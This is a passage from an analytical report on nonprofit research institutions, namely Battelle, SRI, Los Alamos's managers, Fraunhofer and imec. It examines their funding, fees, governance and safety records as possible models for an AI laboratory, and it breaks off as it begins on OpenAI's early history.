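The IRS had been questioning Battelle's tax exemption since 1961. In 1974 Battelle agreed to pay $47 million in federal tax and give up the exemption. Fawcett explained to the congressman that the tax code might define scientific research more narrowly than the will did. To keep the exemption, Battelle might have had to drop many of its activities. If it fought the case, it faced years of uncertainty and perhaps a much larger bill. The trustees chose to pay tax and continue the same work, and Battelle remained a nonprofit and a charity under Ohio law.

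The attorney general's case ended in May 1975. The court's decision set out in detail what the will allowed, and it required Battelle to give $80 million to other charities. Together with the tax, this came to $127 million, more than half of the $225 million portfolio. Battelle had to sell most of its investments and quickly cut its own research and education programmes. In the same year it closed an ocean engineering laboratory in California that it had begun building in 1968, although its history attributes the closure to weak demand.

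Whether the attorney general served the public well depends on what Gordon Battelle meant. If he wanted surplus wealth to go to charities in general, the trustees had withheld money that belonged to others, and only a public official could recover it. If he mainly wanted research, the case took away most of the money the institute could spend on research without a client's approval. Either way, a charity that becomes rich can face a legal challenge over money it has kept for its own purposes, even when nobody has taken any of it.

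The settlement changed Battelle for decades. In a 1980 letter, Fawcett wrote that its net earnings could go only to research or to charitable distributions. Gasbarre reports that it gave at least $1 million a year to charity after the dispute. Battelle also became unusual among nonprofits because it paid federal income tax. This caused trouble when Congress drafted a law to let universities, small firms and nonprofits keep patents on inventions made with federal money. The draft left Battelle out because it defined a nonprofit as a tax-exempt organisation. Fawcett asked in his letter for a wider definition, and the law that Congress passed later that year, the Bayh-Dole Act, also covers scientific nonprofits that qualify under state law, which was one of the wordings he had proposed.

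Battelle has since regained its tax exemption. Battelle's *Disclosures* page describes it as a 501(c)(3) organisation, and NonprofitScan's *Battelle Memorial Institute*, a summary of its tax filings, dates the exemption to October 2002.

### Running the government's laboratories

After losing most of its portfolio, Battelle depended on clients again. A recession in the early 1980s made clients harder to find, and Battelle had to compete with universities whose overheads were often about half as high. According to Gasbarre, a new chief executive, the former General Electric physicist Ron Paul, concentrated on large government contracts.

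In January 1965 Battelle took over the management of a federal laboratory at Hanford, in Washington State, and gained 1,959 employees in one day. The government kept the site and paid the costs. Battelle could expand this quickly without selling shares because its client provided the capital.

This business came to dominate the institute. Battelle's revenue rose from $854 million in 1992 to $5.5 billion in 2011. It jumped from $5.1 billion in 2018 to $8.3 billion in 2019, around the time a partnership including Battelle took over the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Battelle now manages six national laboratories for the Department of Energy, some with partners, and a biodefence centre for the Department of Homeland Security.

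| Battelle, year to September 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue from managing government laboratories | 12,259 |
| Revenue from research contracts | 998 |
| Other revenue | 7 |
| Operating costs | −13,167 |
| **Operating income** | **97** |
| Investment income | 119 |
| Pension charge | −188 |
| Charitable distributions | −18 |
| Interest and other costs | −16 |
| Tax credit | 5 |
| Partners' share of income | −23 |
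| **Net loss to Battelle** | **−24** |

Operating income in 2024 was 73 cents for every $100 of revenue. The year before, it was about 90 cents ($112 million on $12.4 billion), and Battelle had a net gain of $80 million. The 2024 loss came from the unusually large pension charge and makes the year look worse than it was. Accounting rules put a related gain outside the income statement, and with that gain included, Battelle's net assets rose from $1.01 billion to $1.27 billion. The 2024 tax return follows different rules but also shows income and spending almost in balance. Impala's *Battelle Memorial Institute*, which summarises the return, gives revenue of $13.35 billion and expenses of $13.37 billion.

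The margin is thin partly because of how the government pays. On much of Battelle's work, it repays the costs it accepts as allowable and adds a fee, which may depend partly on how well it thinks Battelle has performed. In 2024, Battelle made about $48 million of operating income on $998 million of revenue from research contracts, a margin of nearly 5%. The rest of its operating income, about $49 million, came almost entirely from the laboratories and was roughly 0.4% of their revenue. At that average rate, a laboratory that spent $1 billion in a year would bring in about $4 million, some of which would go to any partners.

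Battelle can operate on such margins because it doesn't have to buy the laboratories. Its own property and equipment were worth only $156 million in 2024, a little over 1% of one year's revenue. A nonprofit could run a very large AI laboratory on the same terms if a government paid for the chips and buildings, but Battelle's history gives no reason to think that fees alone would pay for them. Battelle held about $700 million in shares and bonds in 2024, which would cover its operating costs for less than three weeks.

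The government also provides some of the supervision that shareholders would provide elsewhere. It audits Battelle's costs and can end a contract at any time. At the end of 2024 they had settled overhead rates only up to 2020 and were still negotiating those for 2021 and 2022. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 402956* lists $780 million of federal awards that Battelle spent across 140 programmes in the year to September 2025, and the auditors recorded no findings. This is much closer scrutiny than a donor would usually give, and it weakens the complaint that nobody watches nonprofit managers. But the government is checking that it gets what it paid for, and has no particular reason to ask whether the work fits Gordon Battelle's will.

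Government work made up 99% of Battelle's operating revenue in 2024 and so determines most of what Battelle does. Commercial clients, whom Gordon Battelle had particularly wanted to reach, brought in $109 million, down from $130 million a year earlier. Battelle therefore has a strong interest in public budgets. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, reports that Battelle spent $180,000 on in-house lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including defence, energy and health spending.

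The charitable distributions of $17.8 million were 18% of operating income but only 13 cents for every $100 of revenue. In 2023 Battelle gave $20.6 million, slightly less than its officers and directors were paid ($21.4 million, according to NonprofitScan). That pay may well be legally reasonable, but the comparison shows how little of a very large nonprofit's income may go to gifts. Most of Battelle's public benefit has to come from its research, and so depends on what the government chooses to buy.

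### SRI International

Battelle helped to form SRI, according to Fawcett. Stanford University's trustees founded SRI in 1946 as the Stanford Research Institute, to do research for industry in the western United States. Military work soon became a large part of its business, and in 1969 students who opposed the Vietnam War protested against that work. Many of them wanted Stanford to keep the institute and restrict what it did. The trustees instead chose to separate from it, which they did in 1970. The institute became SRI International in 1977.

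The separation freed Stanford from the controversy but did not end SRI's military research. Stanford had been the only outside body with both the power and a reason to restrict SRI's choice of clients. Afterwards SRI's own board made that choice, and it needed contract income. Having no shareholders does not by itself free a nonprofit to turn down paying clients, because it still has to cover salaries.

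SRI has more regularly used the approach that Battelle took with xerography. When its research produces something that could be sold, SRI may license the technology to a new company in return for shares. Outside investors pay to develop the product. If the company grows, SRI can sell its shares and use the money for its own purposes. Nuance, which made speech recognition software, spun out of SRI in 1994 and went public in 2000.

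Siri is the best-known example. From 2003 SRI led a project for the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to build a software assistant that could learn from its user. SRI set up Siri as a company in 2007, and venture capital firms invested in it. Apple bought it in 2010, reportedly for more than $200 million, and built the assistant into the iPhone. Private investors took the risk of making a product from research that public money had largely paid for, and SRI's stake gave it a claim on some of the gain.

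A sale of that size helps an institute's finances less than its fame suggests. Later investors usually receive new shares, which reduces the founding institute's percentage. An institute that still held a fifth of a company sold for $200 million would receive $40 million. SRI's revenue in the early 2010s was roughly half a billion dollars a year, about a tenth of Battelle's, so $40 million would have covered about a month of its costs. Battelle gained much more because it kept its Xerox shares through years of rapid growth, whereas Apple bought Siri less than three years after Siri was founded.

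SRI has therefore continued to rely on contracts, mainly from the federal government, and its finances have not always been steady. Curtis Carlson has said the institute was in financial trouble when he became chief executive in 1998. Revenue more than tripled before he left in 2014. SRI has also grown by taking over laboratories that companies no longer wanted to support. General Electric gave it the former research centre of the electronics company RCA in 1987. In 2023 Xerox, the company that had made Battelle rich, gave SRI its Palo Alto Research Center, where researchers had developed the laser printer and much of the screen design of modern personal computers.

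## Los Alamos: one weapons laboratory under nonprofit and for-profit managers

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bomb and now makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The University of California ran it alone from 1943 to 2006. Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit consortium of the university, Bechtel and two other engineering companies, then ran it until 2018. Its successor, Triad National Security, is owned by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Texas A&M said Triad would be a nonprofit (Sekar, 2018, *UC retains management of Los Alamos nuclear laboratory with new contract*).

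The laboratory had a for-profit manager for twelve years, and nonprofit managers before and after. The site and much of the work stayed the same. This is about as close as dangerous research comes to a natural experiment on the profit motive, though much else changed along with the managers.

### How a management contract works

The government owns the site, decides what work it wants and pays for it. The manager employs the staff and runs the laboratory. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), one purpose of this arrangement is to let the government use the management skills of industry and universities. *National Laboratories* (1999), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found contracts of this kind at 18 of the Energy Department's 22 laboratories.

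As in much of Battelle's other government work, the government reimburses the Los Alamos manager's costs and pays it a fee. Part of the fee is fixed, and the rest, called the at-risk or award fee, depends on a yearly grade from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

In the financial year to September 2025, NNSA made about $28.5 million of Triad's fee depend on its performance against six goals. Weapons work accounted for 35% of the money, and a goal covering safety, security and services such as finance and computing accounted for 15%, or $4.3 million. According to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad received 90% of the weapons money, 85% of the safety and services money and 89% overall, or about $25.2 million. A safety and services score ten percentage points lower would have cost Triad about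 $430,000. An accident could cost it more than that, because NNSA also expects safe work under the weapons goal.

The manager can also lose the contract, because NNSA can open a new competition instead of granting extra years. Only a for-profit manager can pass its fee on to shareholders, but neither kind owns the laboratory or keeps what it saves on running costs.

### The fee under each manager

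The University of California earned less than $10 million a year for managing Los Alamos. NNSA's *FY2005 Annual Performance Appraisal of the University Of California's Management and Operation* (2007) gives a fee of $7.45 million for 2005, of which $3.5 million was fixed. The total fee was roughly a third of 1% of the laboratory's budget of about $2.2 billion.

In 2003 the Energy Department said it would open the contract to competition for the first time, after financial and security failures had angered Congress. It raised the fee to attract industrial bidders. The Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract* describes a ninefold increase, to as much as $79 million a year. The University of California joined Bechtel and beat a rival team of Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National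 Laboratory* (2005) describes a seven-year contract that could be extended by up to 13 years for good performance.

The fee settled at around $60 million. The new manager also had to pay a New Mexico tax on its receipts. The university had been exempt from this tax as a public body. The National Research Council found that such costs left less money for science, although the fee was a small part of the budget.

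The consortium's contract could have lasted until 2026. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) reports that the consortium failed to earn an extra year four times in a row, and that NNSA then revoked the years it had already granted and looked for a successor. NNSA officials told GAO that safety was a main reason. In Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*, a University of California executive said that removing the profit-seeking mindset had been key to the winning bid. But the university was one of the winners, and according to an earlier GAO review, NNSA's stated aims were better performance, updated terms and changes that advisory panels had recommended.

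Triad's contract offers a fixed fee of 1% of estimated costs and up to 1.275% that depends on performance. GAO gives the previous manager's rates as 2% fixed and 0.5% dependent on performance. Those rates can't have applied throughout the previous contract, because in 2014 about $17 million of the fee was fixed and around $40 million depended on performance, according to *More WIPP Fallout*, a statement by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The terms probably changed in the contract's last years.

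NNSA expected the lower fee rates to save $76.1 million over ten years, about 0.3% of the contract's cost, not counting the $12.4 million it paid for the handover. If Triad's rates still applied in 2025, its fixed fee was about $22 million and its total fee about $47 million. The total is about six times what the university earned in 2005, without adjusting for inflation. When the government returned to nonprofit owners, it kept most of the fee it had introduced to attract companies.

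| Manager | Years | Fee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943–2006 | $7.45 million in 2005 | Energy Department opened the contract to bids |
| Los Alamos National Security | 2006–2018 | About $60 million in a typical year; $6.25 million in 2014 | NNSA ended the contract eight years before its latest possible date |
| Triad | Since 2018 | Roughly $47 million in 2025 (estimate) | Still the manager in 2025 |

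### Safety and security under each manager

Between 2003 and 2005, while the university managed it, the laboratory reported 16 accidents serious enough to investigate, some involving radiation exposure. In 2004 a laser partly blinded a student. The same year, staff believed that two computer disks holding secret data had gone missing, and the laboratory suspended work for about four months. The disks had never been missing. APS News (2006) reported that some people at Los Alamos thought critics had exaggerated the university's failings.

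In the NNSA appraisal, the grade for operations, which includes safety and security, recovered from unsatisfactory in 2004 to satisfactory in 2005. The university still managed the laboratory alone at the time, but it was competing to stay on as a manager.

Some of the harm from the university's decades of running the laboratory took much longer to appear. Between 1956 and 1972 workers released cooling water containing a toxic form of chromium into a canyon. The chromium reached the regional aquifer, where investigators found it in 2005. The Spokesman-Review's *New Mexico rebukes federal agency over nuclear waste at Los Alamos* reports that by November 2025 it had spread under the neighbouring San Ildefonso Pueblo, and that the state planned in 2026 to fine the Energy Department up to $16 million for breaking groundwater standards. A yearly fee could not have deterred the releases, since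 no grader in the 1960s knew of any harm to penalise.

The worst period came under the for-profit consortium. In July 2013 the laboratory paused the main work at its plutonium building, PF-4, after staff broke rules meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction, for example by placing plutonium rods dangerously close together. During the shutdown, outside reviewers found that about 300 of more than 400 safety analyses for such accidents did not meet requirements. Operations did not fully resume until 2017. The consortium may have inherited part of the problem, because GAO had also reported faulty safety documents when the university ran the laboratory.

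On 14 February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store in southern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an absorbent that reacted with the waste. A small amount of radiation escaped above ground, and the store stayed closed until 2017.

NNSA declared a "first-degree performance failure" and paid the consortium $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The consortium also lost a year of its contract, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015). NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) nonetheless rated its weapons work "Very Good", with all 127 main milestones complete, and recorded that the laboratory had itself disclosed the waste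 failures. The fee cut shows that a client can make one safety failure outweigh a year of good production, but the $40 million or so at risk beforehand had not prevented the accident.

Triad's record is better than its predecessor's in some respects. GAO reported in 2022 that staff were reporting more problems before those problems caused harm, that managers had reported their own mistakes, and that Triad had nearly cleared the backlog of faulty chain-reaction analyses. About 465 workers had joined safety teams by early 2021.

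NNSA still gave Triad only 66% to 88% of its award fee in each of its first three years, compared with a median of 94% for Energy Department and NNSA contractors between 2006 and 2016. In February 2021 titanium shards caught fire in a waste drum at PF-4, and NNSA officials found that Triad had not considered certain chemical reactions in its safety analysis. A federal safety board found a similar gap that year and said that such an omission had contributed to the 2014 accident. NNSA officials also told GAO that some operations at PF-4 still put efficiency ahead of safety, even though the laboratory's manager no longer had shareholders.

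The 2025 evaluation is similarly mixed. Triad recovered a plutonium-recycling process that the laboratory had lost in 2013, and it met its target for pits. NNSA also recorded a high number of incidents across the site, including electric shocks, torn gloves on the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium, and a contaminated wound.

### What reviewers found about fees

Scientists at Los Alamos feared that the larger fee would distort managers' decisions. A National Research Council committee repeatedly asked for examples of harm to science and received none. It concluded that the directors still aimed to serve the public. Senior NNSA managers told the committee that the award fee was not a significant motivator, which makes it unclear why NNSA was paying one. The committee worried more about collapsing trust, which was so low that scientists needed approval to buy office supplies. It did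 not ask about safety, and it published its findings in the year that PF-4 stopped work.

In late 2014 an advisory panel set up by Congress went further. It called the management of nuclear weapons work a "dysfunctional system" and wanted to change how the government pays the contractors (ExchangeMonitor, *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*). The panel made 19 main recommendations, according to its co-chairman's statement to Congress, *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Mies, 2016).

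A separate commission on all the national laboratories reported in October 2015, some 20 months after the drum burst, that they had not reached their full potential (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). Rebuilding trust was one of the six themes of its 36 recommendations (Department of Energy, 2016). The commission wanted the Department of Energy to decide what the laboratories should achieve and let the managers decide how, with as few approvals as possible. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, warned in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* that this could weaken supervision. The 2013 and 2014 failures at Los Alamos give this warning some support, because they concerned how staff did the work.

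*NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone) describes an internal NNSA review from 2022, whose six members thought yearly award fees could create a conflict between a contractor's profits and national security. They proposed ten-year contracts without award fees. They also found that the parent companies gave their site managers little help, although access to corporate expertise had been one of the reasons for bringing companies in. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor (2022) quotes NNSA's head as undecided about the proposals. NNSA was still paying Triad an award fee in 2025.

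NNSA moved more of Triad's fee into the at-risk part because it believes this makes a manager more accountable, but the internal reviewers believed that a manager whose fee depends on a grade will work for the grade. If the reviewers are right, nonprofit managers are susceptible too, since universities and research institutes also want the income.

### Whether profit made the difference

Several other changes at Los Alamos could explain the differences between the managers.

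- **Workload.** The Energy Department's budget request for the laboratory rose from about $2 billion for 2018 to $4.6 billion for 2023. Triad added about 1,600 employees in three years and had to install equipment in PF-4 while others handled plutonium there. This probably made Triad's record worse than it would otherwise have been.
- **Waste.** In 2015 NNSA handed the clean-up of old waste at Los Alamos to another office of the Energy Department. Triad looks after new waste only, so it has had less of the kind of work that led to the 2014 accident.
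- **Contract terms.** ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4* reports that NNSA made the extra contract years harder to earn in 2013, requiring 80% of the fee in all five categories instead of four. The consortium's run of four failures probably began that year. Triad's contract also has a clause on safety culture.
- **Reporting.** Under the old rules, a serious classification brought so many extra steps that staff seldom used it. Triad removed some of the steps in 2020. A rise in reported problems may therefore mean that staff are hiding fewer of them.
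- **Supervision.** NNSA's own workforce fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*, so fewer officials now watch the contractors.

The timing of the changes also makes the managers harder to compare. The government replaced each manager after an unusually bad run, and the years after a bad run tend to look better whoever is in charge. The university's recovery in 2005, for example, came before any new manager arrived.

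The other two weapons laboratories provide a rough check. Livermore, in California, moved from the University of California to a for-profit consortium soon after Los Alamos did, with the same four partners plus Battelle. In 2014, when Los Alamos lost 90% of its fee, Livermore earned 91% of the fee for its weapons work, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*. The same consortium still runs Livermore and received an "Excellent" grade for 2025, one step above Triad's, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the local campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. A subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia, and Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that NNSA extended its contract without seeking other bids. For-profit management has not led to a collapse at either laboratory,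 though neither makes plutonium pits, so both avoid some of the hazards of PF-4.

Los Alamos had its longest shutdown and its most damaging accident under the for-profit consortium, which is some evidence against the consortium. But these are only two episodes, and the safety analyses for PF-4 had problems under all three managers. This suggests that the building, the work and the client mattered at least as much as the manager's ownership.

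The evidence is stronger against the hopes that a larger, performance-based fee or a return to nonprofit owners would improve safety. After the government raised the fee several-fold and tied much of it to performance, the laboratory had its worst accident in decades. Staff at PF-4 kept breaking procedures after the laboratory returned to nonprofit owners.

Los Alamos also provides evidence about only a mild form of the profit motive. The consortium could earn at most about 3% of the laboratory's budget and had no product to sell. Unlike shareholders in a frontier AI company, its owners could not grow rich if the research succeeded.

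## Fraunhofer and imec: public base funding combined with industry contracts

Battelle earns almost all its income from one government, so that government decides most of what it does. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German nonprofit with 75 applied research institutes, reduces this dependence by drawing similar amounts from industry, competitive public grants, and base funding, which is public money for an institute's general work. Imec, a nonprofit chip research centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, also has base funding but gets most of its income from companies, many of which compete with one another and pay for the same research. Imec is the harder test of the nonprofit form because advanced chipmaking needs some of the most expensive machines in any industry.

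### The Fraunhofer funding rule

Fraunhofer was founded in 1949 and struggled to support itself in its early years. Companies wanted to hire institutes that already had expertise, but an institute without contracts couldn't afford to build any. Military research money offered a way to pay for it. In the 1970s the German government adopted a more general solution, regular base funding tied to success in winning contracts.

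Contract research makes up 88% of Fraunhofer's spending. According to its 2025 annual report, *Innovations for People and Markets*, base funding may pay for at most a third of this research. The institutes must earn the rest from company contracts, licence fees and competitive public grants. The German federal government provides 90% of the base funding and the states 10%.

The money moves through the system in four steps:

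1. The federal and state governments agree on the framework for base funding years in advance. The current agreement runs from 2021 to 2030.
2. Fraunhofer's headquarters divides the money among the institutes, partly according to how much each one earns from industry.
3. Each institute spends its share on research that no client has ordered yet.
4. The institute uses what it has learned to win contracts and grants, and its success affects its share in later years.

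For many years Fraunhofer's headquarters used a formula to tie each institute's base funding to its industry income. An institute that earned between about 25% and 55% of its budget from industry received roughly 40 cents of extra base funding for each additional euro from industry. An institute outside that range received roughly 10 cents.

If an institute with a €40 million budget earns 30% of it (€12 million) from industry, another €1 million contract would bring it about €400,000 of extra base funding. The same contract would bring only about €100,000 to an institute that earned 20% or 60% of its budget from industry. The lower rate at high industry shares gives institutes less reason to become consultancies. Since governments set the total base funding, one institute's gain comes largely at the expense of the others.

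In 2025 Fraunhofer added a wider test of whether each institute can survive under the model. It covers the institute's current finances, the balance of its income and its capacity for new ideas. Headquarters can intervene in an institute that does badly.

### What the rule produced in 2025

Fraunhofer spent €3.574 billion in 2025, including €3.152 billion on contract research. The table shows where the contract research money came from. Fraunhofer calculates the percentages from a slightly different total.

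| Source | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company contracts | 768 | 24.6% |
| Licence fees from industry | 198 | 6.4% |
| Federal and state project grants | 941 | 30.1% |
| European Union | 157 | 5.0% |
| Foundations, universities and others | 156 | 5.0% |
| Remainder, mostly base funding | about 930 | 28.9% |

Industry therefore supplied 31% in all. Company contracts alone brought in roughly eight times what Battelle earned from commercial clients in 2024. But public bodies provided nearly two-thirds of the money, which helps Fraunhofer keep its German tax exemption.

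Having several sources of income helped Fraunhofer in 2025, when project money from federal ministries fell by 11% but income from industry rose by 11% to a record. It still ended the year with 979 fewer employees and took €60 million from its reserves to balance the budget and meet its institutes' needs.

The reserves matter because Fraunhofer may not borrow from banks or raise money on capital markets. Governments pay for its largest facilities separately. The federal government is contributing up to €500 million to a battery research factory in Münster, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia about €320 million. A research line for chip packaging, which means joining several chips into one unit, will cost about €730 million, more than 95% of it covered by public grants.

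The same pattern appears at a single institute, Fraunhofer IOF, which specialises in optics. Its *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025* lists just over €16.3 million in industry income and €11.4 million in investment in equipment and facilities. That investment equals about 70% of industry income, a share few contract researchers could spend this way without outside help.

### The mp3 patents

Fraunhofer's best-known invention is the mp3 audio format, which its institute in Erlangen developed with university and industrial partners from the late 1980s. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby pitch, so mp3 software stores the hidden sound less precisely or drops it. This can cut a music file to about a tenth of its size with little audible loss.

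Licence fees from companies that sold mp3 players and software brought Fraunhofer about €100 million in 2005. Battelle had taken shares for xerography, but Fraunhofer took fees for mp3. Licence fees end when the patents expire, and the mp3 licensing programme closed in 2017.

Fraunhofer continued to earn licence income afterwards because its engineers had helped to write later audio and video standards. It now offers many of its patents on these standards through patent pools, where the owners of patents essential to a standard license them together. A television maker can then sign one licence covering many owners' patents, and the owners divide the fees.

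Fraunhofer keeps licence income in a reserve that it may use only for its statutory purposes. In 2025 the reserve fell by €97 million to €231 million. Besides the €60 million for the budget, Fraunhofer used €24 million to cover project costs until clients and funders paid, and €14 million for commitments such as solar panels. The remaining reserve would cover a little over three weeks of Fraunhofer's spending.

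Some of the mp3 money also went into the Fraunhofer Future Foundation, a separate body founded in 2008, which gave €11 million to projects at the institutes in 2025. Fraunhofer is less likely than Battelle was to face a legal challenge for spending a windfall on its own research, because its statutes direct any surplus to research and the governments that fund it help supervise it.

### Criticisms of Fraunhofer

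The OECD's *The Fraunhofer Institute* credits the mix of funding with giving the institutes financial stability and keeping them close to what businesses need. That closeness can also be a weakness. The National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) describes Fraunhofer's emphasis on many short projects with near-term commercial effects. This suits German machine makers, who improve their products gradually, but it may not lead to breakthroughs.

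The link between industry income and base funding probably strengthens this tendency, because an institute earns little from industry while it spends ten years on an uncertain idea. Base funding is supposed to protect such work, but it covers less than a third of the budget and must also pay for preparing the next contracts. The National Research Council also warned against giving Fraunhofer too much credit for Germany's exports, which owed much to worker training, local banks and foreign demand for machinery.

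Germany's federal audit office criticised the former Fraunhofer executive board's spending on hotels, meals and cars, and the president left in 2023. In 2025 the senate, Fraunhofer's supervisory body, was still examining the conduct of former board members, and Fraunhofer was cooperating with Munich prosecutors. The nondistribution constraint could not prevent this kind of spending, because it counts as a cost rather than a distribution of profit.

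Fraunhofer's new statutes, which took effect in January 2025, strengthened the senate's power to supervise the executive board and gave the senate permanent committees for audit, nominations and executive board affairs. The senate appoints the executive board and has up to 26 members from research, industry and government.

The reform strengthens supervision but does not separate the supervisors from the clients. The heads of the engineering company Bosch and the arms maker Rheinmetall joined the senate in January 2026, and both lead the kind of company that buys applied research. They may notice waste quickly, but they have less reason to object if an institute neglects research that industry doesn't want.

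### How imec's shared programmes work

Imec grew out of a Flemish government initiative in 1984. It reports more than 6,500 employees and 2025 revenue of €1.2 billion. It mainly works out how to make chips that factories will produce several years later.

A chip factory builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It coats a wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the cycle many times. Each new generation of chips has smaller or differently shaped parts, and a change at one stage can cause defects at another. Researchers therefore need access to a nearly complete production line even to test one new material.

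imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026) describes the industrial affiliation programmes through which companies share the cost. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which compete to make the world's most advanced chips, are all partners. A programme typically works like this:

- **Joining.** Imec defines a research problem that many companies face. A company pays to join, and the fee usually reflects the results that earlier members have already paid for.
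- **Working.** Members send their own engineers, who work beside imec's staff and rivals' engineers in the same cleanrooms. Steering committees review progress.
- **Sharing.** Members can normally all use the common results. A company that wants something for itself alone can pay for a separate project.

Suppose a programme costs €60 million a year. Eight companies pay €6 million each, and public money and equipment makers cover the other €12 million. Each company gets access to the full programme's research for a tenth of its cost.

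Rivals accept this because the research stops well before a finished product. Each firm still has to adapt the results to its own factory, raise the proportion of chips that work, and win customers. Sending engineers also matters because much of the knowledge lies in small adjustments that a written summary would miss.

Imec's nonprofit form helps make the arrangement credible. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so Intel can't buy imec to shut out Samsung, whereas a research company with shareholders could promise to be neutral and later sell itself to one of its members. Imec also doesn't sell its own chips in competition with its partners, who would be reluctant to share knowledge with a nonprofit that planned to take their customers.

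### Machines and public money

Equipment makers join imec on different terms, often contributing machines and expertise instead of cash. Their engineers can then test a machine alongside other makers' equipment and in front of future buyers, while imec gets tools it might not be able to buy. German machine tool makers have long lent Fraunhofer new machines on generous terms.

Imec's most important equipment partner is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The newest type, called High-NA, prints finer details because it gathers light over a wider angle. One machine costs roughly €350 million, more than a quarter of imec's yearly revenue. In 2024, ASML and imec opened a joint High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, where chipmakers could try the technology before installing it. The two organisations formed a wider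 partnership in March 2025 (All About Industries, *NanoIC Pilot Line Officially Opened on the Imec Campus in Belgium*, 2026).

Collaborative research brings in most of imec's revenue. The Flemish government adds a yearly grant, which in the early 2020s was somewhat over €100 million, or about 15% of revenue. Imec also wins public money for particular projects, so the total public share is higher.

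Imec still needs much more public funding when it builds something new. Its newest pilot line, NanoIC, opened in February 2026. It is a small production line for testing processes for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation, the most advanced in mass production. It will cost about €2.5 billion, roughly twice imec's yearly revenue. The European Union is providing about €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and ASML and other companies are expected to provide the remaining €1.1 billion. Public funding therefore covers about 56% of the cost, though the line's main users include some of the world's richest companies.

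### Dependence and export limits

Imec's partners have a large say in its research because their needs shape its technical plans. If TSMC, Samsung or Intel left, imec would lose income, experienced engineers and part of the reason for others to join. It also can't replace ASML, because no other company sells a comparable machine. ASML benefits too, because imec gives ASML's customers a neutral place to learn to use the machines.

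Flemish taxpayers might also ask why they fund research that Taiwanese, Korean and American companies use in factories elsewhere. Imec can point to skilled jobs, new companies and a stronger position for European suppliers such as ASML. But a leading research centre does not by itself create a leading industry, and Europe remains far behind Taiwan in making the most advanced chips.

Governments also limit whom imec can work with. In 2015 imec agreed to develop chip technology in China with the chipmaker SMIC, the telecoms company Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm. The United States later restricted exports to both Chinese companies, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Imec has since cut back its work with Chinese chipmakers. It can thus stay neutral among companies from friendly countries, as long as their governments allow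 the exchange of people, machines and results.

A shared AI laboratory would probably face similar limits. Governments already treat advanced AI chips as strategic goods and could restrict the sharing of powerful models or training methods in the same way.

### Research without mass production

Imec makes prototypes and small batches, and it helps customers arrange larger orders with outside factories. Mass production costs far more than research. TSMC spent about $40 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, roughly 30 times imec's revenue. Imec can work at the frontier on €1.2 billion a year because its partners pay for the factories and take the risk that customers won't want the chips.

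A laboratory that trains and sells frontier AI models pays for both the research and the computers that serve customers, and the leading companies now spend far more than imec's budget. An AI organisation that copied imec would develop training methods, test them on smaller models and leave the largest models to its members.

The division might be harder to maintain in AI than in chips. A company needs a factory to make much use of imec's results, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained model and sell access to it, so members would be more reluctant to share one. Small experiments also may not show how a method behaves at full scale, so a shared laboratory might need training runs nearly as expensive as its members' own.

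Rivals may find it easier to share ways of measuring harm. Since 2021 imec has run a programme that estimates the emissions, water use and materials involved in making different kinds of chips. By 2025 it had 28 partner companies from across the industry. An outside auditor checks the method every year, and chip buyers use the figures in their own environmental reporting. AI companies could similarly pay a nonprofit to develop safety tests for their models without sharing the training methods that give them an advantage. Imec's partners can keep using a polluting process after imec has measured it, and AI companies could likewise release a model that did badly in shared tests unless a regulator, customer or contract stopped them.

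## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: from donations to a capped-profit subsidiary

Battelle and Fraunhofer rely on contracts and public money, and imec leaves the cost of factories to its members. OpenAI had none of this support when it started in December 2015. Its founders planned to pay for advanced AI with donations, but within four years they decided that donations would never be enough. They set up a company that could take investors' money and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

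### The nonprofit and its donors

Before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested in an email that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. He wanted the technology to belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which campaigners wrote to oppose OpenAI's later restructuring.

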